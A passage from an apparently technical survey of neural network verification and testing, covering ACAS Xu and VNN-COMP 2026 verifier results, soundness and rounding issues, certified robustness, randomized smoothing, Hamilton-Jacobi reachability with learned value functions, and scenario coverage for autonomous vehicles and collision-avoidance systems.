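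The ten real specifications took far longer. One of them limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours in total and ran out of time on the other four. The proofs took 1.5 million splits, or about 37,000 per network, which is a tiny fraction of 2^300. Another specification, for a single network, took just over two days. Reluplex also found an input for which a network's output did not match the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

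In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues checked four of the specifications on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. Each problem had a time limit of 116 seconds. Three tools solved all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. One of these tools took 8.4 seconds on the specification that had taken Reluplex two days. The specification that limits "clear of conflict" for distant intruders holds for all 45 networks, including the four on which Reluplex had run out of time.

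Reluplex had also failed to determine whether one network ever advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. The three leading tools each took less than two seconds to find an input for which it does. Some of the improvement comes from faster hardware, since these tools run on graphics processors (GPUs), but a speedup of about 20,000 times on the two-day problem suggests that better algorithms also contributed.

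### What verifiers achieved in 2026

The competition has run every year since 2020 and is the best available measure of what verifiers can do. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and a 24-gigabyte GPU. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and an incorrect answer loses 150 points. On each benchmark, the organisers scale the points so that the best tool gets 100.

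The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. These are the results of the four leading tools and of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that came ninth:

| Tool | Score (of 2,400) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
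| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the problems and had also won the previous year. It combines linear relaxation with branch and bound, and runs many cases at once on a GPU. When it splits a unit, the β part adds the new condition to the linear bounds. The method also uses cutting planes, which are inequalities that rule out combinations the relaxation would otherwise allow. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that α,β-CROWN's developers had by then added a step that removes the parts of a region already proved safe. This reduced the running time by more than half on one class of control problems.

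SuperSimple shows how much branch and bound contributes. It searches for counterexamples, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. On ACAS Xu, it proved 54 of the 139 true specifications. (It ran without a GPU, so the comparison is slightly unfair to it.)

Vibecheck took second place. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University developed it over two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which wrote the code mostly with the language model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines most of the field's techniques, including interval-style bounds and α-CROWN's adjustable slopes, with a fast branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that its developers think may be new.

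The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. The winner proved all 18 specifications for this network. Each specification covers a small region of inputs around one of 18 images and requires that the classification stay the same throughout that region. Some regions allow changes to just one pixel, and others to every value in the image.

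A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The winner proved only 123 of 200 specifications for two image classifiers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, built as transformers (the design behind language models). These classifiers use functions that are harder to bound than a ReLU, and the benchmark's designers had removed the specifications that a simple CROWN-like method could prove. On another benchmark, of image classifiers selected partly because earlier runs had timed out, the winner solved 38 of 60 problems.

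The 94% is therefore a result for these particular problems, not an estimate for a new network. Many of the benchmarks return every year, developers tune their tools to them, and several come from competing teams. Ladner and colleagues list reducing this tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

### Errors in the verifier

A proof can be wrong if the program that produced it has a bug. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer. A new tool called Agate gave the most, 955, and its developer traced its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that garbled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94 and nnenum gave 58. These counts combine false proofs, which can put an unsafe system into use, with invalid counterexamples, which are false alarms that waste an engineer's time but do not make anything less safe.

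False proofs are also harder to detect. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but on most benchmarks nobody knows the right answers in advance. The organisers therefore count a proof as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. For the two small transformers, the tool Act reported proofs of all 200 specifications, 77 more than the winner, and received full marks. The benchmark's designers had excluded most specifications with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. The results don't show whether Act found a better method or some of its 77 extra proofs are wrong.

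The α,β-CROWN team designed another benchmark, SoundnessBench, to catch such errors. It contains counterexamples that the usual search methods are unlikely to find. The winner's only incorrect answer in the main track was on this benchmark.

A method can have a good record without proving anything. SobolBox runs a network on many evenly spread inputs, uses optimisation to push the most extreme outputs further, and declares a specification proved if no output between the extremes it has found would violate it. These answers are not proofs, because they rely on generalization from the tested points to the points between them. SobolBox's developer describes them as "high-confidence but unsound". On ACAS Xu, it declared 115 specifications proved, and the organisers found no mistake.

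The same caution applies to verifiers that do use sound methods. Vibecheck gave no incorrect answers on 3,373 problems, which is good evidence that it works. But anyone who trusts its next proof because of this record is again relying on generalization, from the problems it was tested on to the one they care about. This is equally true of hand-written verifiers.

### Rounding

Even a verifier without bugs usually proves something about an idealised network that computes with exact numbers. Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each operation. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100 million from that result gives 0, but starting with 100 million, subtracting 100 million and then adding 1 gives 1. Two programs can therefore run the same network and return different outputs because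 they add in a different order.

Rounding affects the verifier as well. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and reset the calculation if the error exceeded one in a million, but acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness. A verifier can stay sound by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up, which keeps the true value between them. PyRAT's developers say that it is sound under rounding on an ordinary processor, but they do not claim this for GPUs.

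Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that came within a small tolerance of violating a specification. One tool could then prove a specification while another refuted it, and both would count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample overturns a proof only if it violates the specification with no tolerance when the organisers run the network with one fixed version of the software. A counterexample whose outputs miss by up to 0.0001 still earns points but cannot overturn a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because a borderline counterexample might pass on one computer and fail on another.

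Certification concerns the program that will run on the aircraft. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing network verifiers cannot certify that such a program is free of faults. It treats the network as ordinary software written in C, including all its rounding, and offers 912 test problems for general software verifiers. The largest networks in these problems have 170,000 parameters, about a thousandth as many as VGG-16.

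A safety margin can close part of this gap. In the worked example, y is at most 2 and the limit is 2.5, so rounding would have to change the score by 0.5 to make the claim false. If an engineer can show that the total rounding error is smaller than the margin, the proof also holds for the real program. Without a margin, a proof about exact numbers may not hold once a computer rounds them.

### Proofs that someone else can check

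Verifiers could remove much of the need for trust by writing down their proofs. For the example network, the record would list the three cases and, for each one, the inequalities that add up to the bound:

- x1 + x2 negative: y ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, with x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ −1, so y ≤ 2.
- x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both zero or more: y = 2·x1, with x1 ≤ 1, so y ≤ 2.
- x1 + x2 zero or more, x1 − x2 negative: y = x1 + x2, with x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1, so y ≤ 2.

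A separate program, the checker, then confirms that the cases cover the whole square and that each sum is right. It does not search for anything, so it can use exact fractions and be short enough for people to inspect closely. The verifier may have bugs, use rounded arithmetic or come from a language model, because the checker rejects the proof if the verifier makes a mistake.

Katz and colleagues named checkable proofs as a future goal in 2017. Several groups have since published methods for producing them, and Ladner and colleagues describe making such proofs compulsory as a long-term aim for the competition. The proofs can be large because they have to account for every case the verifier closed. A search with half a million splits leaves about as many cases to check, and if the search grows exponentially, so does the proof. The checker also confirms a claim about the network as computed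 in exact arithmetic, so the certificate still needs a margin for rounding.

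## Guarantees around test points and guarantees over a whole domain

Most proofs about image classifiers cover a small region around one picture. A classifier f has local robustness at an image x₀, with radius ε, if

f(x) = f(x₀) for every image x in which each value is within ε of the same value in x₀.

If the values run from 0 to 1, these images fill a box with sides of length 2ε. A radius of 8/255 lets every colour value change by up to about 3% of the brightness range, which most viewers would barely notice.

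A locally robust answer can still be wrong. A network that labels every image a truck, for example, is locally robust everywhere. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness. Standard accuracy is the share it classifies correctly, with or without a proof.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

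Ladner and colleagues give current values for six classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained with state-of-the-art methods. The training penalises a network for errors on slightly altered images and for weak interval bounds, which makes later proofs easier. Three of the six networks have a standard design with seven layers (CNN-7), and three have a wider version of it. CIFAR-10 is a collection of 32-by-32 pictures in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has larger pictures in 200 classes. Kaulen ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

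| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

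A larger radius greatly reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained for 8/255 misclassified more than 40% of the unaltered test images, and the verifier could certify only about 35%.

The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, which used about 35 days of computing. For the wide network at 2/255, this leaves 14% of the images undecided, so the share it classifies correctly and robustly could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%. The range for the narrower network is 66.04% to 72.62%. Its certified accuracy is higher, but that may be only because it is easier to verify.

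### From the test images to the next image

A certified accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 images means 6,604 proofs, each covering one box around a test image. None of them covers a new photograph unless it falls inside one of those boxes. Expecting 66% of new photographs to have the same property requires generalizing from a sample to a distribution. If the test images are a random draw from the photographs in use, this estimate is accurate to within about one percentage point at 95% confidence. It is still a statistical claim about how often local robustness holds, even though each proof behind it is exact.

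A user could instead run the verifier on every new photograph. It might prove that small changes to the photograph leave the predicted label the same, but it would not show that the label is correct, because nobody has labelled the new photograph. The proof could also take more than 1,000 seconds.

The boxes cover almost none of the input domain. With a radius of 8/255, each box has sides of length 16/255, so it fills (16/255)^3072, or about 10^−3694, of the space of 3,072-value images. The boxes around 10,000 test images fill at most about 10^−3690 of the space, and a trillion test images would raise this to about 10^−3682.

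### Which images count as realistic

One objection to this calculation is that nearly all of the space is coloured noise that no camera will ever produce. The certificate could be limited to realistic images, but the specification would then have to define "realistic", and nobody has a formula for that either. In practice, researchers use a learned generator, a neural network trained to produce images from a few numbers, and certify every image it can produce.

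In one of the competition's benchmarks, a generator network takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and returns a camera image of up to 64 by 64 pixels. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier has to prove that this estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator for every combination of the five inputs within small ranges. The domain has only five dimensions, although the images have thousands of values.

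Another benchmark does the same for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera. The benchmark's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that vary the scene. In a third benchmark, a generator slants a given handwritten digit by varying amounts, and the verifier must prove that a classifier identifies the digit correctly at every slant within a small range around the typical one.

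These proofs cover every image that the generator can produce from the allowed inputs. However, the generator learned from a finite set of images, so the claim that it can produce the images a real camera will take relies on generalization. A little sensor noise is almost certainly enough to put a real photograph outside what the generator can produce. In the distance benchmark, a learned network also evaluates the result. If the generator draws a car too far away and that network makes the opposite error, the proof still succeeds.

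Geometry can sometimes replace the learned generator. The MetaRoom benchmark uses dense 3D scans of rooms to compute how each pixel changes when the camera moves. The allowed movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 1/4,000 of a degree.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify local robustness for classifiers that are too large for a verifier, and it doesn't require access to their weights. It replaces the classifier f with a classifier g, which makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs f on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise added to each value in the image usually follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

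Suppose that f answers "cat" on a share q of all possible noisy copies of an image x₀. For a slightly different image, the cloud of noisy copies moves by the same small amount. The two clouds overlap heavily, so the share of "cat" answers cannot change much, whatever f does. In the worst case for a given q, g still answers "cat" for every image whose straight-line distance from x₀ is less than

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(q),

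where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and q is above one half. For σ = 0.25 and q = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(q) is 2.33 and r is 0.58.

The certifier can't try every possible noisy copy, so it tries perhaps 100,000 and calculates a lower bound on q with, say, 99.9% confidence. The certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, even though it covers only one image. It applies to g, which has to run f many times for each answer.

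For a fixed r, the guaranteed change per value shrinks as the number of dimensions d grows, even though d does not appear in the formula for r. If all d values change by ε, the image moves a straight-line distance of ε√d. The largest box that fits inside the radius r therefore lets each value change by up to r/√d, the conversion given in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023). With r = 0.58, this is 2.7/255 for an image with 3,072 values and 0.4/255 for one with 150,528.

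More noise would increase r, and researchers initially hoped that larger images could tolerate it. Two papers from 2020 proved limits on this. Distance measures form a family with a parameter p, where p = 2 is straight-line distance and p = ∞ is the largest change in any single value. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* shows that, for p above 2, the largest radius that smoothing can certify shrinks as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). For boxes (p = ∞), this is 1/√d. Other kinds of noise, added independently to each value, do essentially no better than normally distributed noise.

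*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) extends the limit to a much wider class of smoothing methods. It also mentions that one might avoid the limit by measuring more about f than how often it returns each label. One algorithm that does so is 100 times slower.

According to *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), a certified radius measured in straight-line distance also cannot exceed 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a certain share of the noise. If σ stays fixed, the ball's radius grows roughly as √d, so the limit stays roughly constant as the dimension d increases. The limit tightens only if the total amount of noise must stay fixed as images get larger.

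### Proofs that cover every state

Some control systems have so few dimensions that a verifier can cover the whole domain. The competition's cersyve benchmark contains problems of this kind, which come from Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. The state of a machine is the list of numbers that describe it at one moment, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. Yang and colleagues train a network to mark a set of states as safe, and then use a verifier to prove two properties of every state in the set:

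- The state is within the safety limits.
- The controller's next step leads to another state in the set.

A machine that starts in the set stays in it and never breaks the limits. When the verifier finds a counterexample, the network trains on it and the verifier runs again.

This worked on all nine tasks, which have two to six dimensions. The final proof took half a second for a two-dimensional sliding mass and about five minutes for a five-dimensional robot dog. For a six-dimensional robot arm, it took only 5.5 seconds because the arm's motion follows linear equations, but the verifier had to run 15 times before the network passed.

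The proofs made a practical difference in the robot dog task, where an earlier network without a proof had classified a state as safe even though the dog, starting from that state, came too close to an obstacle. But the verified sets are cautious, containing between 40% and 96% of the states that are really safe. The figures are lowest for the robot arm and for a cart balancing a pole.

When the machine's motion is nonlinear, Yang and colleagues replace its equations with a small network fitted to sampled movements. Their proof covers every state of this approximate machine, which they acknowledge differs from the real one. Applying the proof to the real machine relies on generalization from the sampled movements, unless someone bounds the approximation error.

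The networks are tiny, with two hidden layers of 32 units, but verifying one for a four-dimensional system could still take more than two hours before Yang and colleagues changed the training to make proofs easier. They note that the work typically grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Other factors matter too. Verifiers in the 2026 competition solved logic formulas with up to 100 inputs, but the networks for those formulas have only one hidden layer and do not control anything.

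Proofs can also handle more dimensions if they cover less of the domain. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) certifies where a swarm of six drones can go over 100 time steps. The swarm's state has 72 dimensions, but the guarantee is local, like one for a box around a test image. It covers only starting positions and velocities within 0.05 of one given start.

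### Computing the safe set on a grid

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the largest possible safe set directly, instead of training a network to propose one. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest collision or other failure, with negative values for states already in failure. The value V(x, t) is the smallest value l reaches between time t and a final time T, starting from x, if the controller steers as well as possible and any disturbance, such as wind or a hostile aircraft, is as harmful as possible. If V is zero or less, the disturbance can force a failure.

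The calculation runs backwards. At the final time, V equals l. One short time step Δt earlier,

V(x, t) = min { l(x), max over controls, min over disturbances, of V(x′, t + Δt) },

where x′ is the state that the machine reaches after the step. A computer evaluates this at every point of a grid, then moves back another step, until it reaches the start. For points between the grid points it interpolates, so the result is a close approximation rather than a strict proof.

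A standard example has one aircraft pursuing another. Three numbers describe the encounter: two for their relative position and one for their relative heading. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, solved it on a grid with 81 points per dimension. The same resolution in more dimensions would require:

| Dimensions | Grid points | Memory at 4 bytes per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 531,441 | 2 megabytes |
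| 5 | 3.5 billion | 14 gigabytes |
| 6 | 280 billion | 1.1 terabytes |
| 9 | 1.5 × 10^17 | 600,000 terabytes |
| 13 | 6.5 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^13 terabytes |

Chen and Tomlin wrote in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (2015) that problems become intractable at about five dimensions. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) puts the practical limit on standard hardware at six. Its five-dimensional example uses 122 points for one dimension but only 13 for another, which keeps the total to 159 million. Faster computers help little, because at 81 points per dimension, each added dimension requires a machine 81 times as powerful.

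Coarser grids lose accuracy. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) notes that attempts at seven dimensions quickly accumulated numerical errors. Using a system's structure works better when its parts move independently. Chen and Tomlin show that a computer can then solve each part on its own small grid and combine the results exactly.

### Replacing the grid with a network

DeepReach, Bansal and Tomlin's method, stores V in a neural network instead of on a grid. Training picks random states and times, measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the equation for V, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Because the error is computed from the equation, nobody has to supply correct values. Training starts at the final time, where V is known, and gradually works backwards.

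The size of the network depends on how complicated V is, not on the number of grid points. Bansal and Tomlin used this approach for a nine-dimensional problem in which three vehicles avoid each other, and for a ten-dimensional driving problem. The networks that Givens and colleagues trained have fewer than a million weights, even for a 13-dimensional drone problem.

DeepReach loses the check at every grid point. The network satisfies the equation only approximately at the states it was trained on, and its values elsewhere rely on generalization. An error in the wrong direction labels an unsafe state as safe.

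In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) bound this error by sampling. They draw random states from the set that the network marks as safe, simulate the vehicles from each state under the learned controller, and count the failures. In the three-vehicle problem, 731 of 3,684,118 simulations failed, so with 90% confidence at least 99.979% of the set is safe. The number of simulations needed for such a bound does not depend on the number of dimensions.

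The method also lets an engineer trade safety for a larger set. If the engineer allows no failures in the sample, the set fills 56% of the state space and is at least 99.999% safe. Lowering the required safety to 99.974% enlarges the set to 81% of the space. But in a harder problem, landing a rocket while avoiding no-go zones, no part of the original DeepReach solution reached 99.99% safety. Lin and Bansal had to retrain the network on simulation results to recover a set that did, and it filled 19% of the space.

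The sampled guarantee permits a small share of unsafe states without showing where they are, and a moving vehicle or an opponent may reach them more often than random sampling would. It also leaves out the worst-case disturbances that the grid method includes. Lin and Bansal name these as future work.

Results from Givens and colleagues suggest that this matters. They tested DeepReach as a safety filter, which takes over the steering when the learned value drops to zero. They used a six-dimensional version of the pursuit problem, whose exact solution is known from the three-dimensional one, so they could start every run from a safe state. Against an opponent that had learned to attack, 16% of runs ended in a collision without a filter and 9.8% with DeepReach, although the network mislabelled only 1.2% of the unsafe states. Their own method, ConDR, trains the network to err on the side of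 caution. It mislabelled only 0.06% of the unsafe states, but 7.8% of runs still ended in a collision.

Givens and colleagues also prove a condition under which a learned function would be fully reliable. Training should keep a certain error term at or below zero. If the term never exceeds some δ at any state or time, then moving the alarm threshold from zero to δT is enough to catch every unsafe state. This condition must again hold over the whole domain, but they estimate δ from 200,000 samples, which shows with 99.9% confidence only that the limit holds on 99% of the domain.

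Other groups have worked in many more dimensions. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reaches 40 and *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) reaches 500, both on an artificial problem that can have any number of dimensions. Lee and colleagues warn that samples cover such spaces only sparsely and that the resulting errors can make unsafe states look safe. Accuracy can also fall as dimensions increase. In *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026), the network's predictions that a state can reach the target set were right 94.7% of the time in 10 dimensions and 85.4% in 50, when checked against a comparison solution. Givens and colleagues had no correct solution to compare with for the 13-dimensional drone, because nobody can compute one.

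## Scenario-based testing of autonomous vehicles

Nobody can write down equations for everything that drivers, cyclists and pedestrians might do, so a carmaker cannot compute a safe set for a self-driving car as an engineer can for two aircraft. Carmakers instead test the car on a list of scenarios, which are described courses of events, such as another vehicle cutting in. How much they can infer about real traffic from a car passing these tests depends on how thoroughly the tests cover each scenario and whether the list leaves out any kind of scenario that matters.

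### From open traffic to a list of tests

Engineers usually describe scenarios at three levels, following *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018). A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a slower car cuts in from the next lane". A logical scenario replaces the words with parameter ranges, such as a speed difference of 10 to 60 km/h. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter, such as a speed difference of 40 km/h. Only concrete scenarios can run in a simulator or on a test track, and one logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many of them. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) calls a concrete scenario with pass and fail criteria a test case.

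The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, has a precise criterion for cut-ins. Two parameters describe the encounter: the speed difference v, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by v. The automated vehicle must avoid a crash if the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in is more than

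v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2.

Here β is the vehicle's maximum braking (6 m/s² if no passengers are standing or unbelted), ρ is the 0.1 seconds it needs to start braking, and τ is the 0.3 seconds it needs to reach full force. For a speed difference of 40 km/h, the limit is 1.18 seconds. The vehicle therefore has to pass a concrete scenario with that speed difference and 1.3 seconds, if the other car was visible for long enough beforehand.

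Describing a real cut-in takes more than two numbers. Rain, low sun and the colour of the other car can all affect what the cameras detect, and the vehicles keep moving throughout. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (Zhou, Ma et al., 2025) describes even the simple case of one car following another by the starting conditions and the leading car's speed at every time step. With steps of a tenth of a second, a ten-second scenario has more than 100 dimensions.

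*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) describes a widely used six-layer model developed by PEGASUS, a German research project. The model sorts the factors in a driving situation into layers that range from road geometry to weather. Engineers build logical scenarios from these layers, then discretize them by dividing each parameter's range into a finite number of values or bins. The usual coverage metric is the share of bins, or of combinations of bins, that contain at least one test.

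Such a metric needs a fixed set of parameters, which is awkward when the number of vehicles keeps changing. Mühlenstädt and Bause instead represent each traffic scene as a graph, with vehicles as nodes and relations such as "follows" or "drives alongside" as links. They then check how much of the recorded traffic matches a set of typical patterns.

### Covering pairs instead of every combination

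A logical scenario with ten parameters that each take five values has 5^10 = 9,765,625 combinations, the same number as in the earlier grid for ten inputs with a safety margin of 0.1. A simulator that takes one minute per run would need more than 18 years to run them all.

Software testers often instead use a covering array of strength t, in which every combination of values of any t parameters appears in at least one test. Covering all pairs (t = 2) takes at least 25 tests, because two parameters with five values each have 25 combinations.

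For up to six parameters, 25 tests are also enough. Number the values 0 to 4, run one test for each pair of numbers (i, j), and set the six parameters to

i, j, i + j, i + 2j, i + 3j and i + 4j,

keeping only the remainder after division by 5. The values of any two parameters determine i and j, so no combination of the two can appear twice in 25 tests, and all 25 combinations must appear.

For ten parameters, the tester runs two blocks of 25 tests. In each block, every parameter follows one of the six formulas. Several parameters may share a formula within a block, but no two may share a formula in both blocks. Any two parameters therefore have different formulas in at least one block, and that block contains every combination of their values. Since there are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to assign two formulas, these 50 tests cover every pair of values for up to 36 parameters. Five blocks, or 125 tests,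 are enough for 7,776 parameters, more than the 3,072 values of the small image.

The number of tests therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of parameters. But it grows exponentially with t, as these limits for ten parameters with five values show:

| Strength t | Tests needed, at least | Tests needed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 125 | about 1,200 |
| 4 | 625 | about 7,400 |
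| 5 | 3,125 | about 42,400 |
| 6 | 15,625 | about 234,000 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

(The upper limits for t = 3 to 6 come from choosing tests at random. A random test contains a given combination of t values with probability 1/5^t. With the number of tests in the table, the expected number of missing combinations falls below one, so at least one list of that length has none missing. Good algorithms find shorter lists.)

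A covering array of strength t includes every combination of values for any t parameters. If every failure depends on at most t parameters, the array therefore finds every failure that testing the whole grid would find, but it can miss failures that depend on more. With five values per parameter, any three parameters have 125 combinations, and fifty tests include at most 50 of these, so they miss at least 60%.

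### Do failures come from few factors?

There is good evidence that failures in ordinary software usually depend on only a few factors. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, compared fault reports for medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. Depending on the system, a single factor was enough to trigger 29% to 68% of the failures, at most two were enough for 70% to 97%, and at most three for 89% to 99%. No failure needed more than six. This fits how people write programs, since a fault is often in a branch that runs only when a few variables have particular values.

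A neural network has no such branches, and its output usually depends on all its inputs at once. The slight image changes that cause misclassification often alter thousands of pixel values by a tiny amount each. The parameters of a driving scenario also don't determine what the camera records. Two runs with the same rain, speed and gap can produce different images, and the network may recognise the pedestrian in one and miss them in the other. Passing one test of a combination is therefore weak evidence that the combination is safe.

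Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, adds the statistical objection that a covering array ignores how common each situation is. A learned system will always make some errors, so the important measure is how often it makes them in use. His example is a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and a tester with the opposite mix measures 86%. For the actual mix of cats and dogs in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%.

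This objection applies to the pass rate. Failed tests from a covering array can still reveal faults to the developer. According to Mühlenstädt and Bause, most coverage arguments in the car industry consider one factor at a time, or combinations of two or three.

### Covering the operating conditions of a collision-avoidance system

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, which for a car include roads, weather and speeds. EASA, the European aviation regulator, expects applicants to show that their test data cover the whole ODD of a learned component "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". EASA suggests dividing the parameter space into small boxes but does not specify how complete the coverage must be.

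*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026) proposes a procedure for checking that tests cover a system's operational design domain (ODD). The engineer first merges related parameters, such as the type and intensity of rain, then determines which parameters depend on each other and whether the dependence follows from physics or only appears in data. Physical dependencies become constraints that remove impossible or harmless combinations. The engineer divides what remains into bins and checks which of them the existing tests have reached. Combinations of bins without a test are the scenarios to run next, and the procedure ends when every remaining combination contains at least one test.

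Stefani and colleagues tried this on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has only five variables, so they didn't need to merge any parameters:

| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the intruder | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
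| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 values | 9 | 1 |
| Combinations | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

Most of the reduction comes from the two variables with a single bin. Using one bin for the previous advisory assumes that a test with one previous advisory is informative about the other eight, which is doubtful because Katz and colleagues found that the ACAS Xu networks tend to favour repeating their previous advisory. Using one bin for the intruder's vertical speed assumes that the intruder flies level. This was true in Stefani and colleagues' simulated encounters, but a real intruder may climb or descend.

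Another reduction removes encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart to collide in the time left. A conflict means a vertical distance of less than 100 feet. If τ is the time to closest approach in seconds, the aircraft can get that close only if they start within

min(1,500, 100 + 3,200·τ/60) feet

of each other vertically. Ten seconds before the closest approach, for example, this is 633 feet, and from about 26 seconds it includes the whole altitude range. The formula again assumes a level intruder. If both aircraft can change altitude at full speed, the gap can close twice as fast, and the whole range already matters at 13 seconds.

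The last reduction removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, about half of all combinations. Together, the two constraints reduce the 192,000 combinations to 76,416. Stefani and colleagues consider diverging encounters non-critical because the distance is growing. However, this assumes that both aircraft continue as they are, and the system is meant to change what one of them does. Suppose the aircraft is below the intruder and descending, and the network wrongly advises it to climb. This advice could create a conflict, but a test suite that fully covers the reduced space might never trigger it.

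Stefani and colleagues had 1.97 million recorded states from earlier projects. These covered only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.36%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 (2.62%). In the first set, each covered combination held about 300 states on average. The low coverage is unsurprising because the earlier simulations had other purposes, but it shows that a large number of tests is not evidence of good coverage.

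Even 100% coverage would not show that the network behaves correctly throughout each bin, as Stefani and colleagues acknowledge. A bin spans 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical speed and one second, and a single test anywhere inside it is enough to cover it. For networks as small as those of ACAS Xu, a verifier could instead prove a property for every point in the bin.

The reduction also relied on simple physics. For cars, many dependencies, such as the one between rain and speed, appear only in data. Statistical models can show which combinations are rare, but testers can leave those out only if the regulator accepts a claim about probability instead of completeness.

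### Scenarios missing from the list

Testing every scenario on a list provides no evidence about scenarios that nobody thought to include. The number of missing scenario types is also unknown, and dividing the listed scenarios into finer bins does not reduce it.

If traffic consisted of n equally common types of situation, a test fleet that met them at random would need about n(ln n + 0.58) encounters, on average, to see every type at least once. For 1,000 types, that is about 7,500 encounters. This is known as the coupon collector's problem. But real situations differ enormously in frequency, and the rarest ones determine how many encounters the fleet needs. A type that accounts for one encounter in a million takes a million encounters, on average, to appear for the first time.

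Nobody knows n for real traffic, but there is a way to estimate how much is missing without it. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing:

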